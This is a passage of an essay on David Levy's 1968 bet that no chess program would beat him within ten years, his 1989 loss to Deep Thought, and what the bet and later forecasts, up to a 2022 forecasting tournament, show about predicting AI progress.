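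By then Levy could see that programs were catching up, and he wanted no more bets. He recalled offering $1,000 at that point to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and persuading *Omni* magazine to add $4,000. He probably had the order wrong, because *Byte* had reported in December 1978 that he was offering $5,000 to anyone whose system could beat him in a match within five years. The offer may have started then and later lost its time limit, since Levy remembered it as lasting for the rest of his life.

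Nobody seriously threatened to collect until the team that had built the machine ChipTest produced its successor, Deep Thought. Michie telephoned to propose a match, and Levy played Deep Thought in December 1989 at the London headquarters of the British Computer Society. Kopec helped him prepare again. Levy was out of practice, and he judged the program significantly stronger than he had been even at his best. He predicted he would lose 4–0.

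Levy lost all four games, as Thompson (1990) also records in *ComputerChess History*. He got a very good position in the first game but still lost. He told Newborn that the program "could just see too much".

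## What the result showed about forecasting AI

By December 1989 computers had done what McCarthy predicted, but later than he expected. The result seems to show that AI experts are too optimistic, though McCarthy's own explanation was that he had expected a different kind of program. Levy won the bet but later underestimated how good chess programs would become.

### How far off was the ten-year forecast?

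Sixteen years after the bet, Levy still beat the computer world champion 4–0. After 21 years, he lost to Deep Thought by the same score. McCarthy's ten-year forecast was therefore too short by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.1.

It is hard to be more exact, because Levy did not play a comparable match in the five years between. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he also had not competed seriously for more than ten years when he faced Deep Thought, so a program could have overtaken the Levy of 1989 some time before it was good enough to beat the Levy of 1978. On the other hand, a program probably had to be better than Levy by ordinary standards before it could overcome his anti-computer strategy and win.

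Ratings point to the later part of the range. Levy (1984) writes in *The intelligent gamer* that Ken Thompson's Belle became the first program to reach a US master's rating in September 1983, with 2203. Levy's peak was about 2510 on that scale. According to Regan, Berliner's Hitech was the first program recognised as passing 2400, in 1988. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen that same year and earned a rating of 2552. If these are US ratings too, Levy at his peak could have expected 65% of the points against Hitech and 44% against Deep Thought.

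Regan also estimated strength from the moves themselves, by comparing them with the choices of a strong modern program. This helps to separate Levy's decline from the computers' progress:

| Player | Games | Estimated rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Toronto, 1978 | 2280 | ±415 |
| Cray Blitz | World computer championship, 1986 | 2605 | ±315 |
| Levy | Against Deep Thought, 1989 | 1820 | ±560 |
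| Deep Thought | Against Levy, 1989 | 2885 | ±325 |

The margins of error are huge because each estimate rests on a handful of games. Cray Blitz may have been better by 1986 than Levy had been in Toronto in 1978, but the figures are too rough to establish that, or even that Levy got worse. The 605-point gap between Deep Thought and the Levy of 1978 is more convincing, and it supports his own judgement that even at his best, he would have lost to that program. The likeliest date for programs overtaking the Levy of 1978 is about 1988, twenty years after the bet.

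Being wrong by a factor of two is not terrible for a technology forecast. Simon's prediction that a computer would be world champion within ten years was wrong by a factor of four.

The bet is also weak evidence about AI experts in general. Levy had four opponents, but they all bet on the same event, so this was closer to one failed forecast than to four. They also weren't a fair sample of the field, because Levy was looking for people who thought he would lose, and researchers who agreed with him had no reason to bet. In 1977 Berliner, who was also an AI researcher, gave Chess 4.5 only about one chance in ten.

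### The wrong kind of program

Levy told the Computer History Museum that McCarthy, in his letter to him, regretted that progress had come from brute force. Levy felt much the same. In the 1979 *Omni* interview that Afflictor excerpts, he said he would be "much happier" with a world-champion program that looked at few moves but did so intelligently.

The letter does not excuse the forecast, though. Neither of Levy's accounts of the party mentions a method, and allowing any method could only improve McCarthy's chances. If McCarthy had insisted on a program that played the way he wanted, he would have had to wait until after 1989.

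Levy took a broader view of intelligence in his 1984 article, arguing that if chess masters need intelligence to play well, a program that outplays them must also exhibit intelligence. By that standard, the program McCarthy had predicted arrived about ten years late.

There is also some dispute about how far brute force deserves the credit. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that grew out of Deep Thought, lost a match to Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. Simon and Munakata, in their half of Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, argued that chess knowledge explained most of the improvement between the two matches. The machine had become twice as fast. By their estimate, each extra ply multiplied its work by four or five, so the added speed was worth less than half a ply:

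extra depth = log 2 / log 4.5 ≈ 0.46 ply

Yet the grandmasters who watched saw a clear change in how it played. Simon and Munakata attributed the change to a large library of openings, better scoring of positions and an ability to treat different kinds of position differently.

This is a good argument about one year, but it barely applies to the previous twenty. Levy told *Omni* that the top programs of 1979 examined up to two million positions a move. Simon and Munakata give 18 billion for Deep Blue, 9,000 times as many. If each ply multiplies the work by six, that is enough to search five ply deeper. Regan reports that Thompson found a gain of about 200 rating points per ply when he played versions of Belle against each other, although a later experiment found smaller gains beyond seven ply. Speed could therefore account for several hundred points, and McCarthy was right to be disappointed.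 But he had not been completely wrong about the method, since his 1971 design also had a very fast search at its lowest level.

### Levy's own forecasts

Levy made four predictions in a 1973 statement, and the two about his bet were correct. He won in 1978, and he would still have won if the bet had run ten years longer, at least in the sense that no program had beaten him in a match by August 1988. He lost to Deep Thought in December 1989.

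The other two predictions went badly. No program gained the International Master title before the turn of the century, but only because computers could not hold FIDE titles, as a contributor pointed out in the Usenet discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993). Deep Thought had a grandmaster's rating by 1988, and in 1989 it beat Levy, an International Master, in every game.

Levy had also called an electronic world champion science fiction. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, but the title was not at stake. Vladimir Kramnik, a later world champion, writes in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer (2018), *Man Versus Machine*, that he was "absolutely convinced" Kasparov was still much the stronger player. But he thought that by about 2010 no human had any chance. Even if the 1997 match is discounted, then, Levy's prediction held for at most a few more years.

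Levy's mistake in 1973 was about as large as McCarthy's in 1968. Levy expected a program of International Master strength to take at least 27 years, and it took about 15, so he overestimated the time by a factor of 1.8. McCarthy had underestimated it by a factor of about two.

Levy changed his mind long before he lost. After Toronto, he wrote that his opponent was "very, very much stronger" than he had thought possible when he made the bet, and that "Now nothing would surprise me (very much)." By the time of the *Omni* interview, he was "absolutely sure" that a computer would eventually be a "terrifyingly good world champion", an idea he would have called nonsense ten years earlier. He expected computers to become at least a hundred thousand times faster within a decade, and thought that computing power alone would overwhelm the best human players.

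### A case of Scotch

Levy also made a much narrower bet, about the endgame of king, rook and pawn against king and rook. At the 1974 US computer championship in San Diego, he told the programmers of CHAOS that they could not get a computer to play it perfectly for both sides within a year. They bet $100 and paid him at the next year's tournament, admitting that they had not managed to start. The Chessprogramming wiki reproduces Levy's account.

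He then made the same bet with Vladimir Arlazarov of the Kaissa team and lost. Levy gave two accounts of this bet. In 1988 he said they made it at the 1977 world computer championship in Toronto. In his earlier account, which the Chessprogramming wiki also gives, they made it in Moscow in December 1974, staking twelve bottles of vodka against twelve of Scotch, with a deadline at the end of 1975. The Soviet grandmaster Yuri Averbakh was to judge. Early in 1976 Levy received a telegram reporting that Kaissa had passed Averbakh's examination on 27 December, four days before the deadline. The earlier account must be right, because Averbakh published an article called "The Bet" in 1976, before the Toronto championship.

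Ken Thompson was at the San Diego tournament too, and remembered Levy saying that computers would never play this endgame. Thompson went to his room, did some calculations and decided that a computer could build a table with the right answer for every position, then look up its moves instead of searching for them. When he explained this the next day, Levy objected that it would take too many ply. Thompson replied that depth did not matter with this method, but Levy dismissed the idea. Thompson went home and worked on endgames for about ten years.

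Levy reasonably objected that programs that searched ahead would struggle, and he was probably right. But he mistook a limit of one method for a limit of computers. McCarthy made a similar error when he assumed that a strong program would need something like human thought.

### Later predictions

In his 1984 article Levy made four predictions for the twentieth anniversary of *Creative Computing*, which would have fallen in about 1994:

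- **A program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game.** This happened in 1988.
- **Fewer than 1% of personal computer owners would be able to beat the best program at their favourite game of skill.** This was probably right for chess, since shop-bought machines were playing at master level by 1990. It sits awkwardly with his prediction about Go.
- **A program would play bridge as well as a strong club player.** Levy did not propose a test, so this is hard to score.
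- **No program would play Go above beginner level.** This has the same problem, because it depends on who counts as a beginner.

In 1984, a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree on whether a program would ever beat the world champion, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Two years later Levy estimated when it would happen by plotting programs' results against people from 1967 to 1985 and extending a straight line through them. The line pointed to 1994, although in 2005 he remembered that it had pointed to 1997 and was "spot on". The 1993 Usenet discussion takes the 1994 date from a book that Levy and Newborn published in 1991, so the 1997 result cannot have influenced it.

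The same discussion lists answers from a poll of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 world computer championship. They included Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Thought, and Robert Hyatt of Cray Blitz, who revised his answer in the discussion. Compute! (1990) adds a forecast from Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery.

| Forecast | Made in | Year given | Error against 1997 |
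|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's straight line | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Median of the poll | 1989 | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Mean of those who gave a year | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy's answer to the poll | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Adams | 1990 | 1994 at the latest | At least 3 years early |
| Hyatt, revised from 2000 | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

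Levy forecast much better by drawing a line with a ruler than by using his own judgement. Three years after drawing it, he gave the poll a date twenty years later than the line's. Hyatt's forecast became less accurate as he learned more about the difficulties. He had spent a couple of years working on the problem of when a lone advanced pawn is a strength and when it is a weakness, and concluded that programs needed much better knowledge before they could beat someone like Kasparov.

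Kasparov underestimated computers too. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) report that a journalist asked him in January 1988 whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Ten months later, a computer beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

In 1996 Levy told *Popular Science* that Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0 if he wanted to, and that he would stake his life on it. Kasparov lost the first game but won the match 4–2. Levy later guessed that the machine had been 150 to 200 rating points weaker than Kasparov. Even a 200-point advantage gives an expected score of only 76% per game, so the chance of six straight wins would have been less than one in five.

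Levy did not expect Deep Blue to win the rematch either. He explained that years of people "predicting progress faster than it came" had conditioned him to doubt it. The doubt that had served him well in 1968 had become a bias by 1997. Berliner and colleagues showed the same bias in 1990, when they warned that forecasts had overestimated the gains from deeper search "time and again" and concluded that more depth without more knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future.

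After Kasparov's defeat, Levy (1997) reviewed these forecasts and worked out who had been nearly right and how far off they were. He compared the experts' guesses with two extrapolations, one from positions searched per second and the other from the yearly gain in playing strength. He now ranked Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand.

### What an even-money bet reveals

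McCarthy stood to win or lose £250. If he gave a program probability p of beating Levy in time, his expected gain was:

£250 × p − £250 × (1 − p) = £250 × (2p − 1)

This is positive only if p is above 50%. So if McCarthy was betting to win money, the bet shows that he thought a program would probably beat Levy by August 1978, and that Levy thought it probably wouldn't. McCarthy's probability could still have been 55% or 95%.

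The result teaches more if the two men's forecasts were far apart. Suppose McCarthy thought a computer had a 55% chance of beating Levy in time, and Levy thought it had a 45% chance. Levy's win was then only 1.2 times as likely on his view as on McCarthy's, which is weak evidence against McCarthy's judgement. If they thought 95% and 5%, it was 19 times as likely. Levy said he was "absolutely certain" of winning. He remembered McCarthy as "really firm" at the party where they made the bet, but that is hard to turn into a probability.

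An even-money bet also covers only one date and one level of play. Levy would have won the same amount if programs had not improved at all since 1968, but they had improved enough to win one game against him and nearly win another. Papert revealed a little more than the others by offering to bet on five years, which implied that he put the chance above 50% even for the shorter period. It would have been even more useful to ask everyone for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a program beating Levy.

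Still, the bet was better than most predictions about AI. It had a deadline and an event that people could check, even if the details were loose, and whoever was wrong lost money. Levy was also much less likely to misremember his side of the bet than the date on his 1986 graph, where a mistake could go unnoticed. The bet may have slightly influenced its own outcome. In 1979, Levy supposed that the publicity had made people want to write the program that would beat him.

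### Do AI experts usually expect too much?

AI forecasts in McCarthy's day were too optimistic. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review of past forecasts, quoted in New Savanna's *Chess as THE prototypical problem for AI* (2022), cites a claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Muehlhauser suggests that ideas about chess may have encouraged some of this optimism, since solving chess seemed close to solving AI. More recent forecasts do not follow this pattern. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey that asked experts about 32 milestones six years before ChatGPT, and judged their predictions "just right" overall.

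Forecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored 38 of the tournament's questions in 2025. On four AI benchmarks, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems achieved, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, only 9.7%. For a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. There were only four AI questions, and fast progress in general would make all four forecasts too low together. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Extending the slow gains of the early 1970s in a straight line would have worked well for Levy's bet too, giving a date only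 a few years after programs actually caught up with him.
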